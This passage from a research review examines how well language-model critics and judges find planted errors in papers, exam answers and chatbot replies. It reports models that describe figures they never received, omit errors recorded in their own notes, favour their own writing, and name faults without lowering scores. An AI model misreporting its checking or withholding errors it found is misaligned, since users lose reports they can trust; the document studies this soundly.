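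Another limit is the quality of the planted errors. One of the researchers inspected 40 of them and judged 33 to be valid, five ambiguous and two not errors, so no critic should be expected to score 100%. The benchmark also penalises systems that prioritise. It has a median of 46 planted errors per paper, while the systems coarse and Reviewer3 return only five to ten comments per paper. Their low scores are partly due to these short lists, which many authors would prefer.

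### When the error is something missing

The errors described so far all involve incorrect text. Litvak also created errors by deleting text, because the mistakes he planted in a first attempt were so basic that the models found nearly all of them. The final version of his test has 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The errors concern statistics, measurement, causal claims and how far the results generalise.

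The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer that cost about $50 per paper, caught 57, and Reviewer3 caught 30. Newer models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60. Litvak warns against reading much into gaps of a few errors, and he did not check every planted error by hand.

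Pooling the output of all the systems in Litvak's test brought the total to 93, including 22 of the 29 errors that the best system missed. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from differences between models. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect with OpenAIReview, which found 72% of the errors with GPT-5.5 and 83% when they combined the output of six models. The other models therefore caught about two fifths of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed. But the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard wrote more than 3,600 comments between them, or over 360 per paper, so an author who pooled them would have no practical way to pick out the comments that identified planted errors.

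The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the information about preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis, made before the study) and the statement that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, so a careful referee would ask about this.

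Omissions are hard to spot partly because they leave no faulty sentence to find. A critic can check a stated sample size of 29,000 against the abstract, but noticing a missing preregistration statement requires knowing what such a paper should contain. The edited text also looks normal, since many real papers never mention preregistration.

Models seem to have difficulty recognising a gap even when they don't need that background knowledge. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), as Litvak describes it, models received both an original document and a version with parts removed, and had to identify what was missing. They did badly, even though they could compare the two versions. A reviewer's task is harder because they see only the edited version.

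This complicates the case against generic comments. "Please state whether you preregistered the study and report all measures" would fit almost any psychology paper, and it would have caught one of the seven errors that every system missed. For omissions, a standard checklist may work better than a close reading, which is guided by what the text contains. The comment is useless if the paper already includes the statement, so the critic has to check before asking.

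### False alarms

A high detection rate is less useful if the author has to discard dozens of imaginary errors. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, false positives were fairly rare. With the one-sentence prompt, 1% to 9% of the three models' clear-cut complaints were false. With the longest prompt, the rate was 3% to 6% on astrophysics but 12% to 23% on machine learning. The 471-word checklist, which did so well on detection, also raised more false alarms on astrophysics, at 17% to 27%.

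A higher rate of false complaints doesn't always mean there are more of them. On the machine-learning papers, the longest prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9, but it reduced the total number of complaints from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. The model had dropped many general complaints, which are rarely wrong but may be less useful.

Mathematical complaints were the least reliable. The checks rejected 30% of them in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of general complaints. A critic that sticks to safe remarks about consistency and presentation will therefore look more accurate than one that tries to verify the equations. Some of the rejections may be mistaken, though, because the researchers checked mathematical complaints with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that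 the whole system found in the astrophysics papers. The three models that judged general complaints agreed with each other only moderately, which suggests that it is often debatable whether a minor complaint is real.

User votes also provide some evidence about precision. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6 and let users vote on its comments. Of more than 27,000 comments, users liked 407 and disliked 283. A model guessed why users disliked each of the 283, classing 39% as false positives, 17% as trivial nitpicks, 15% as unreasonable demands for detail, and 22% as correct points that the author had dismissed. This suggests that users disliked comments more often for being wrong than for being trivial, but very few users voted, and the researchers never learned their actual reasons.

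### Why some benchmarks report much lower rates

Models found a much smaller share of the errors in FLAWS, a 2025 benchmark by Xi and colleagues. It has 713 papers, each altered to include an error that undermines one of its main claims. When each model could name up to ten suspicious passages, GPT-5 found 39% of the errors, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 35%, Grok 4 found 23%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 22%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 20%.

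These are older models, but the scores are probably low mainly because of how the errors were selected. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the errors, and filters then removed those that the same model classed as too easy or could find again, leaving only 7% of GPT-5's and 39% of Gemini's. You therefore can't use the scores to estimate how many serious errors GPT-5 would miss in an ordinary draft. The filters also put GPT-5 and Gemini at a disadvantage, since each had already failed to find the surviving errors it wrote. GPT-5 still came first, but Gemini may have come last partly because it wrote nearly two thirds of the errors.

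FLAWS also shows how well the models rank the errors they find. The models were instructed to list the most significant passage first, yet only 19% of the planted errors appeared in GPT-5's top three, about half as many as in its top ten. Even when GPT-5 identified the passage that broke a central claim, it often ranked several others above it. Some of those other passages may have contained genuine errors from the original papers, but most probably did not, because the papers had all passed peer review at a leading conference.

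Small specialised models can miss nearly all the planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested the detector from *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), which is based on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. Neither found more than 3% of the errors in either field. Training on human reviews evidently taught the second model to write review-like text but not to check a paper, so a tool that advertises how closely its output resembles referees' reviews may still be poor at finding errors.

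The quality of the surrounding text also matters. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models as critics of other models' answers on nine tasks, including translation, summaries, mathematics and programming. Good answers were harder to critique effectively than poor ones, and mathematics and programming were harder than the other tasks. GPT-4-turbo wrote the best critiques of single answers, scoring 7.8 on a scale where the reference critiques counted as 8, but it had an advantage because it had written the first drafts of those references, which people then corrected. The models are long out of date, but the pattern makes sense, because a polished answer may have a single error that is easy to miss instead of the many faults found in a poor one.

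Naturally occurring errors would avoid most of these doubts about planted ones, but collecting them takes a lot of work. Xi and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by Son and colleagues with 91 such errors in 83 papers, taken from withdrawn papers and from a website where readers report problems in published work. Withdrawal notes often don't specify the error, so people have to read the papers and locate each one by hand.

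## Errors a model can recognise but leaves out of its critique

A low detection rate does not show why critiques miss errors. As with the library critique, the model may have been unable to recognise the error, may not have checked for it, or may have noticed it and left it out. The first problem calls for a better model, the second for an instruction to check, and the third for a better way to choose which findings to report. The third would also be the most direct evidence that critics prefer superficial comments, because the model would have left out a serious error it had recognised.

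### Recognising a flaw without describing it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much a model can recognise but not put into words. They trained five OpenAI models of increasing capability to summarise some aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had any flaw, and critique it. Each model learned all three tasks together, so whatever helped it judge a summary should also have been available when it wrote a critique.

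They then compared three quantities:

- G, for generation, is the average quality of the model's answers.
- D, for discrimination, is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it judges less likely to be flawed.
- C, for critique, is the quality when the model criticises each of two answers, a person rates how valid and serious each criticism is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

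The gaps between them are

$$\text{GD} = D - G, \qquad \text{GC} = C - G, \qquad \text{CD} = D - C.$$

Suppose that 60% of a model's summaries are flawless. If the model writes two and keeps the one it judges better, the share rises to 72%, a GD gap of 12 points. If a person instead chooses between the two with the help of the model's critiques, the share rises only to 66%, so the GC and CD gaps are 6 points each. The person using the critiques gets half the improvement that the model gets by using its own judgement.

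On summaries, Saunders and colleagues found a positive CD gap, meaning that the models' critiques fell short of their judgement. The gap stayed about the same as the models grew, although larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. The gap was also positive on a type of logic puzzle, but negative on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions. It was probably negative there because C relies on something outside the model to check each critique, so the model can guess at a flaw and get credit if the guess is right. The summary critiques had the same advantage and still fell short of the model's judgement, which makes that gap harder to dismiss.

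A positive CD gap doesn't prove that a model left out an error it had recognised. As Saunders and colleagues point out, the model might recognise a writer's style and predict that the answer is flawed because that writer makes more mistakes, without identifying a particular one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *FindTheFlaws* that someone can correctly reject a solution without finding what is wrong with it. Their datasets therefore include experts' notes on the specific errors in flawed solutions, so that researchers can check the reason as well as the verdict.

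One of the 2022 experiments limited the effect of writing style by using pairs of summaries written by the same person, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. The largest model picked out the honest summary more accurately with a yes-or-no judgement than with its critiques. Generating more critiques and keeping the one the model scored as most helpful improved accuracy, but it levelled off below that of the yes-or-no judgement.

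Saunders and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over severe criticisms. The model learned to score helpfulness from labels that recorded only whether a critique was valid and helpful, so correcting a typo could count as much as exposing a false claim. In one randomly chosen example, a summary said "principals" instead of "principles", and all five distinct critiques were about that word. In a separate test, people who saw eight critiques of each answer chose better answers than people who saw one, which suggests that a single critique often leaves out something the model could have mentioned. Even with eight critiques, their choices seemed worse than the model's own judgement.

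These models learned to critique by imitating people, without the reinforcement learning that later became standard, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. The distinction between judging and explaining is still useful.

### Asking for errors instead of a review

A simpler way to check whether a model can recognise errors it leaves out is to change the prompt. In a pilot for *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) got much more useful answers by asking specific questions, such as whether a paper contained an error, than by telling the model to "write a review". For their main experiment, they wrote 13 short computer science papers, each with a planted error, and gave them to GPT-4 with three prompts that all asked it to identify false claims.

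GPT-4 found 5 of the 13 errors when it received the whole paper, 6 when the prompt also included a worked example, and 7 when it received the paper a few sentences at a time. An error counted as found if GPT-4 identified it in at least one of three attempts. The totals differ only slightly, but for two of the papers, GPT-4 missed the error in all three attempts with the whole paper and found it in all three when it read the paper in parts. It was looking for errors both times, so reluctance to criticise can't explain the misses. It could evidently recognise these errors but didn't examine the relevant claims closely enough.

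GPT-4 probably couldn't recognise the six errors that it missed in all nine attempts. None of those papers contained a full proof of the false claim, so GPT-4 would have had to refute it from its own knowledge.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, ran a much larger test of the same idea, planting 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and leaving in the evidence that contradicted each one. Some edits changed a number in the abstract so that it no longer matched the results, for instance by raising a speed-up from 2.25 to 2.5 times. Others reversed a conclusion or a trend, or rewrote the description of a figure to contradict what it showed.

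The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, two open-weight models that can read images. Both were well behind the best models by 2026, so their detection rates are a poor guide to those of models such as GPT-5.5. With an ordinary request for a review, they caught 12.1% of the errors on average. They caught 22.2% when the prompt also told them to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the text's claims about figures against the images.

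| Model | Input | Ordinary request | Told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral Large | Text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral Large | Text and figures | 14% | 25% |

In ordinary reviews, Pixtral did best on errors visible in a single sentence. It caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" improvement with a p-value of 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Qwen caught at most 3% of the numbers that contradicted another part of the paper. A model of its size can surely tell 2.5 from 2.25 side by side, so it probably failed to find the other number or didn't search for it.

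Direct evidence also shows that some of the apparent checking never happened. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the models hadn't received, despite an instruction to write "not assessable" when figures were missing.

The checking instruction named the kinds of comparison that would expose many of the planted errors, so it probably worked better than a general request to be careful would have. Alharbi used it only on the altered papers, so its effect on false positives is unknown. Pixtral also had an unusual advantage, because it had proposed the errors and later judged which reviews had caught them. Alharbi checked 63 of those judgements by hand and agreed with 92%.

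In Alharbi's experiment, the models missed most of the contradictions, even when instructed to look for them. Alharbi concludes that their reviews identified only surface-level weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because Alharbi planted no presentation flaws and didn't compare the topics of the comments.

Readers could not have learned this from the models' scores. Human referees gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. The models' averages were all between 7.0 and 8.1, including those for rejected papers. When Qwen acted as an editor and was given both the reviews and the full paper, it agreed with the conference's decisions 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted every paper with an average model score of at least 6.

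Deference to prestigious authors doesn't explain the missed errors or the high scores. Alharbi listed highly ranked universities as the affiliations on some copies of each paper and invented institutions with modest-sounding names on others. Qwen's average scores were 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 with the prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with the modest ones, and Pixtral's varied just as little. Neither kind of affiliation had a significant effect on error detection. This doesn't rule out feedback sycophancy, since the affiliations gave the models no information about what the user wanted to hear.

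### Errors in the notes but not in the review

Neither of these experiments recorded what the model had identified before it wrote its answer. *ProReviewer* describes an agent that keeps such a record as it reads a paper section by section, logging claims, questions and notes. The agent marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to verify, then writes its review from the log.

The researchers tested the agent on three altered copies of each of 115 papers from Dycke and Gurevych's dataset. One copy had a conclusion that didn't match its result, another had an exaggerated finding, and the third had a result that contradicted the conclusion. The agent, which runs on a model with 8 billion parameters, reported 27% of the errors. The best competing system, which uses a model about 50 times as large, reported 21%. Another model judged whether each review had caught the error. In a comparison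 with human labels, about 12% of the catches it accepted were wrong, so the true rates may be slightly lower.

To find out why the agent missed errors, the researchers sampled 150 misses, 50 of each type, and compared the agent's log with its final review. In 22 of the 50 cases with an altered conclusion (44%), the agent had recorded the inconsistency in its log but left it out of the review. In one example, the agent had marked a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, but the only weaknesses it listed in its review were missing baselines and limited ablations, two of the most common generic complaints.

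The agent reported 27% of the altered conclusions. If the sample is representative and 44% of the ones it missed were in its log, reporting those too would have raised the detection rate to about 59%. This estimate is generous, because some log entries may have been too vague to count as a detection, and it rests on only 22 cases from one small system. Larger models may choose better among their findings, although GPT-5 had a similar problem in FLAWS, where it often ranked the planted error below several other passages.

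The agent may have been cautious rather than drawn to superficial comments. It was told to "only add when confident based on evidence" when writing the final review, and a claim marked as weak may not have met that standard. Some caution would have been reasonable, since people who checked 172 log entries cited in its reviews found that 13% misrepresented the paper. Reporting everything suspicious in its log would have caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

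The other misses had different causes, one of which was a lack of checking. When the researchers had changed a result, the agent failed about half the time to compare the altered value with the relevant table or figure. For example, it recorded a claimed improvement as supported although the table showed that the method no longer beat its competitor. Some of the exaggerated findings reversed a causal claim, so that "A causes B" became "B causes A". The sample contained 12 of these, and the agent mentioned only 3, vaguely. To catch one, it would have had to work out from the design of the experiment which direction the evidence supported, which may have been beyond such a small model.

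### Did the model already know?

An instruction to check may raise the detection rate by making the model do work that it would otherwise have skipped, so a higher rate doesn't show that the model had already recognised the errors. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, for instance, Claude Code made calculations when given longer instructions but ran no code with the one-sentence prompt, so it didn't have the results of those calculations to leave out.

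Extra computation might also help regardless of the instruction. Researchers could test this by comparing a checking prompt with one that asks for equally long reasoning about something else, such as the paper's novelty. If both raised detection by the same amount, the extra computation would be responsible. If only the checking prompt raised it, what the model reasoned about would matter more.

The existing evidence tentatively suggests that directing a model to specific parts of a paper helps more than having it reason for longer. Litvak found that running the same model three times added nothing. In Liu and Shah's experiment, GPT-4 never found two errors in three attempts with the whole paper, but found them every time when it read the paper in parts. However, several short attempts aren't equivalent to one long one, and reading in parts also made GPT-4 reason at more length about each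 claim.

Even a clear answer to that question wouldn't show that the model had withheld anything from its critique. A model that finds a contradiction only when told to look may not have noticed it before.

Researchers could better test for inability by asking the model about the passage itself. They could take an error that the model missed in its review, show the model the altered sentence next to the evidence against it, and ask whether the two agree. If the model can't tell, it lacks the ability to recognise the error. If it can, the researchers could give it the whole paper and ask only about the altered sentence, so that it has to find the evidence itself. A model that succeeds at this could have caught the error in its review, but either didn't check the sentence or left the error out.

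This test would need to include unaltered sentences too, because asking about a single sentence suggests that something is wrong with it. The model should also have to explain the error, since it could correctly judge a sentence to be wrong but for the wrong reason.

Researchers need to see what the model recorded before it wrote the review to tell whether it left an error out or didn't check for it, as in *ProReviewer*'s comparison of log and review. An error in the notes but not in the review is an omission, but one in neither is harder to classify because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, as Liu and Shah caution about GPT-4's explanations. Researchers also can't tell from the notes why the model left an error out. The reason could be low confidence in the finding, limited space or sycophancy towards the author.

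## How much surface changes and substantive errors move a model's verdict

A model's critique can name an error that doesn't affect its verdict (the score or recommendation given with the critique). In tests on research papers with models from 2024 and 2025, broken reasoning, typos and messy formatting hardly lowered the scores. Style mattered far more in a 2024 test on chatbot answers, where a sarcastic tone counted against an answer about seven times as much as a factual error.

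Researchers measure these effects by making copies of a text that each differ from the original in only one respect. For example, a version of the earlier library paragraph might say that visits rose from 371 to 412, which supports its conclusion, and a model might give it 8 out of 10. One copy adds a misspelling, and another swaps the two numbers so that visits fall. If the model gives the misspelt copy 7 and the contradictory copy 7.5, the misspelling lowered the score twice as much as the contradiction. The misspelt copy also serves as a control, because almost any edit can change what a model writes. A lower score for the contradictory copy means little unless harmless edits lower the score less.

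Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Review Systems*, used an early form of this design. They added errors to papers and compared GPT-4's reviews before and after. They concluded that GPT-4 was good at detecting exaggerated claims but bad at noticing when authors hadn't followed expected norms. Later studies that measured scores found that even exaggeration changed them little.

### Broken reasoning in research papers

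Dycke and Gurevych ran the most careful of these studies. They treat a paper's argument as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, which is the paper's claimed contribution. Suppose researchers run a new translation system and an older one on the same news reports (the method), and the new one scores three points higher (the result). They can conclude that the new system translates news better, but a finding that it translates better in general would go beyond that conclusion.

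GPT-4o mini extracted this chain from each paper by listing the paper's claimed contributions, keeping those that depended on experiments, ranking them by importance, and linking each one to its conclusions and results. Three researchers checked 139 of the extracted pieces and found 77% accurate. Dycke and Gurevych then tightened the prompts.

The model then broke the chain in one of three places, starting with the most important finding:

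- It made a finding claim more than the conclusions supported. For example, a speech system that had beaten text-only systems and earlier speech models now beat "all existing models".
- It added an invented result to a conclusion. A paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy on maths problems now also mentioned a 7% gain, which no experiment had shown.
- It weakened or reversed a result but left the conclusion alone. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

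It applied each change throughout the text, tables and captions, but not the figures. This produced 391 copies with broken logic from 133 papers accepted at AI conferences, as well as 540 copies with only surface edits.

Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve reviewing setups. Nine used general models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, a smaller DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4) with either a short generic prompt or a conference's guidelines. The other three were TreeReviewer, which has several model instances discuss different aspects of a paper, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, two models trained on peer reviews.

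No system reacted significantly more to broken logic than to surface edits on any of the three measures: the number of remarks about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

To compare systems, Dycke and Gurevych divided the gap between the two average reactions by the spread of the reactions to surface edits:

$$z = \frac{\left|\,\text{average reaction to broken logic} - \text{average reaction to surface edits}\,\right|}{\text{standard deviation of the reactions to surface edits}}$$

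Each setup's score is the average of *z* over the three measures. The twelve setups scored between 0.02 and 0.13, while the simulated reviewer that always mentions the planted flaw scored 1.70, so the ranking among the twelve means little. The formula also ignores the direction of the gap, so a setup that rated the broken papers more highly could rank first.

The samples may have been too small to detect a weak reaction, but by a rough calculation they should usually reveal a gap of about a fifth of the standard deviation, so the systems can't have been reacting strongly. They may still have caught some errors. In the test of *ProReviewer*, which used altered copies from the same dataset, the best competing system reported about a fifth of the errors. If a reviewer catches one error in five and takes a point off each time, its average score falls by only 0.2, which could easily be too small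 to distinguish from the random changes that any edit causes.

Some of the planted flaws were also mild. The researchers who checked a sample judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about which ones (their agreement was 0.20, where 1 is perfect). They disagreed, for example, about edits that only inserted the word "significant". A busy human referee might also overlook a claim to beat "all existing models", and without human reviews of the same copies, it's hard to know how strong a reaction to expect.

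The systems in this study were insensitive to broken logic, which is a serious fault in a reviewer. But surface edits such as bad spelling also had an average effect close to zero for most systems, so the study doesn't prove that models give more weight to style than substance.

The surface edits did change which comments the systems made. In a sample of 48 papers, Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of each original with the review of its surface-edited copy. Only 27% to 57% of the distinct points appeared in both, depending on the system. They take this as a sign that the models rely on superficial features of the text. However, a small change early in a model's output can alter everything after it, so the new comments may have nothing to do with the spelling or layout. Their advice to average over several harmless versions of a paper makes sense either way.

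Dycke and Gurevych also conclude that automatic reviewers clearly can't check a paper's reasoning. That is too broad, since GPT-5.5 later caught most of the false claims and flawed experiments planted in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues. Even for the systems they tested, Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish failing to find the relevant passage from failing to recognise that the logic is wrong.

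### Missing methods marked as poor presentation

GPT-4o's scores changed just as little in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, which used 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024. GPT-4o edited copies of the papers to exaggerate their novelty, remove technical details of the method, or add typos and disorganise the text, and then reviewed the copies. On a ten-point scale, the average overall score fell by 0.04 for exaggeration, 0.07 for missing details and 0.04 for typos and disorganised text. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the largest was for removing technical details, the most substantive edit.

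The only significant change was in the separate scores for contribution, soundness and presentation, where removing details of the method lowered the presentation score but not the soundness score. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o mistook a soundness problem for a presentation problem. But the average fall rounds to 0.00 on a four-point scale. If each of the 508 papers got one whole-number score, that is a net loss of at most two points across the sample. It's hard to see how this could be significant unless the researchers scored many copies of each paper. They also give an example of a review that confuses the two kinds of problem, which shows that this happens but not how often.

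A critic can notice a serious problem but treat it as a flaw in presentation. Suppose a report on a drug trial doesn't say how the researchers decided which patients received the drug. A critic writes "the procedure section is unclear" and takes a point off for presentation, without recognising that the omission puts the trial's result in doubt. If doctors gave the drug to their healthier patients, those patients might have recovered without it. The author will probably just tidy the wording, and an editor who looks at the soundness score will see no warning. Anyone counting comments by topic would also record this one as presentation, so some comments that look superficial may be serious objections that the critic failed to spell out.

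However, GPT-4o's classification is defensible in this experiment. The researchers removed descriptions of the methods but didn't change the underlying experiments or whether the papers' claims were true. A reader of the edited paper can't tell whether the authors did something properly and forgot to describe it or never did it. A good comment would identify the missing detail and the claim that depends on it, and then it would matter little whether the comment appeared under presentation or soundness.

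The researchers also had GPT-4o act as a senior referee, who reads the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply before making a recommendation. In this role, it scored the damaged papers higher than the originals. With a prompt based on ICLR's template, scores rose by 0.47 for exaggeration, 0.48 for missing details and 0.47 for typos and disorganised text. Such different faults are unlikely to have raised scores by almost the same amount, so the rise probably comes from something the damaged copies had in common. GPT-4o had made all the edits, and the researchers suggest that it favours its own writing. They could have tested this by having GPT-4o score its own harmless rewrites of the papers.

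In this role, GPT-4o sometimes pointed out a fault without lowering its score, as when it noted that the authors hadn't fully answered the reviewers. Another reviewer's verdict could affect the score much more, depending on the prompt. When the researchers changed a review's conclusion to a strong rejection, the score fell by 1.65 points with a minimal prompt, 0.58 with the ICLR template, and only 0.01 when the model had to score each aspect separately.

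### Sarcastic answers and wrong answers

The best-known evidence that judges favour style comes from chatbot answers rather than research papers. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. They took all the answers from the best-performing model in their set, a small model based on Llama 3, and applied one type of change at a time. To make the answers wrong, they changed one important fact in each by hand, for instance changing a claim that something always holds to say that it never does. GPT-4o mini made the stylistic changes, with instructions to keep the facts, and also judged the answers.

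| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

The percentages are relative to the original score. A model that originally scored 50 would have scored about 44 with a factual error in every answer and 2 with a sarcastic tone. For someone who relies on the answers, a factual error would usually be worse than a sarcastic tone.

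The comparison is imperfect because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one fact. The judge heavily penalised rudeness and brevity, but it penalised bland wording less than a factual error, so it didn't weight style in general above accuracy. The penalty for brevity may be partly justified, since an answer compressed as far as possible is often harder to follow, even if it keeps all the facts.

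The judge may also have missed many of the errors, because it had no reference answer to check against and GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024. It couldn't penalise an error it didn't detect, however much weight it gave to accuracy, whereas any competent reader can detect sarcasm. The 13% therefore reflects both how often the judge detected errors and how heavily it penalised the ones it detected.

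Feuer and colleagues tried to measure the weighting more directly. They had judges score each answer on five criteria as well as overall, then compared models' average scores. Across four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. They infer that the judges mainly rewarded style.

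But the same judge gave all the scores, so its overall assessment of an answer may have influenced its style scores. Better models also tend to be better at several things, which would produce high correlations even if the judge gave most weight to correctness. The low correlation for conciseness is more informative because it fits the large penalty for short answers.

These figures come from 2024 judges and shouldn't be used as estimates for current ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that more recent judges can keep the same verdict both when an edit shouldn't change it and when it should. This resembles the pattern in Dycke and Gurevych's reviews more than it resembles a strong preference for style.

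### Naming a fault but giving it little weight

Researchers need both a judge's reasons and its score to tell whether it noticed a flaw and how much weight it gave that flaw. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) provides both for a mock Thai bar exam. Three qualified examiners and 26 models gave the same 15 essay answers marks out of 10, and all had the question, the official answer and the official marking rules.

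In one answer, the candidate reached the right conclusions about a company's dealings but never cited Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code. This section protects people who dealt with the company in good faith, and the official answer treats it as decisive. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all pointed out the omission, yet gave the answer 5.5 or 6. One examiner gave it 1, and the other two gave it 7 and 8. Two other answers had the same omission:

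| Marker | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |

Compared with Examiner A, the three large models seem to have noticed a fatal flaw and barely penalised it, but they were slightly harsh compared with Examiners B and C. The marking rules don't settle the matter because they don't specify how to rate reasoning that is missing a decisive section. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good.

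The examiners were in effect disagreeing about whether the omission was superficial. The candidate had discussed good faith in the first answer without naming the section. Examiners B and C accepted that discussion as adequate reasoning, so for them the answer mainly lacked the section's name. Examiner A thought a legal argument had to rest on the right provision, so for A the omission was a substantive error. Experts can therefore agree on what is missing but differ by six or seven points on how much it matters.

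Testing how a model weights faults requires a standard for how much each fault should lower the score. When experts disagree this much, a difference from one expert's score doesn't show that the model's score is wrong. Averaging the experts' scores doesn't provide a standard either. The examiners' average for the first answer is 5.3, close to the large models' scores, but no examiner scored the answer anywhere near 5.3. The exam board could provide the standard by adding a rule for missing provisions, and researchers could then check whether models follow it.

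*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the qualifying exam for a Polish tribunal on public procurement, model judges' evaluations often diverged from those of the official examining committee. That is a good reason not to replace the committee with a model, but here too we can't tell from the divergence alone whether the judges missed faults or weighed them differently.

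GPT-5.4 Mini is a clearer example of a model that identifies errors but doesn't mark them down. According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, it consistently commented that the candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but still placed the answers in the category for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. No examiner's interpretation supports this. Examiners B and C also gave high marks, but they did so because they thought the reasoning was good.

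Scores can also fail to reflect a fault because the judge uses too few points on the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, although its written comments were coherent. A judge like this could notice a new error, describe it accurately and still give the same score, unless the error was big enough to move the answer to the lower score. In a paired-edit study that recorded only scores, the judge would appear not to have reacted.

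The study covers only 15 answers, and the disagreement comes from three answers to one question. But 22 of the 26 models gave those three answers an average score of at least 5, and none consistently matched Examiner A. The instructions also affected how strict the models were. When the researchers withheld the marking rules, the average score GPT-5.4 Pro gave the 15 answers rose by 0.87 points.

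### Flagging an answer for the right reason

To rule out lucky catches, Shah and colleagues count an error as caught only if the judge gives the right reason for flagging it. They focus on errors where a text cites a document that a newer one has replaced. Their examples come from the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. The publisher of these documents records which ones have replaced others.

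For each of 48 cases in which a new document replaced an old one, the researchers built one answer that wrongly cited the old document and two correct answers. One correct answer cited the new document, and the other cited the old document in reply to a question about a date before the replacement existed. They also added correct answers citing documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. A judge that rejects every answer citing an older document would catch every error but also reject many correct answers.

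Shah and colleagues gave the judges the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some runs, they added a line from an official-looking record that listed whether the cited document was still in force. They had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed the old document as in force for 24 of the errors. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

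| Judge | Documents only | Documents and faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Gemini could recognise these errors from the documents, but it missed almost all of them when the record contradicted the evidence. This is much stronger evidence that a model can fail to report errors it can find than a low detection rate alone. In most of the missed cases, the judges passed the answer without raising any problem.

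It is less clear whether the judges detected the conflict without reporting it or stopped checking for one once they had the record. In an exploratory run, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, and the other judges rarely or never did. The original list of permitted reasons may therefore have kept Gemini from reporting some conflicts it had detected, although the new option may also have prompted it to check for them.

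A judge that always follows the official record adds nothing to a simple lookup and fails wherever the lookup fails, though trusting the record is often sensible because official records are usually right. When the researchers described the record as an unverified note or warned that it was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost, while Gemma recovered at most 5 of 13. Those three judges also raised more false alarms about documents that a newer document had only updated.

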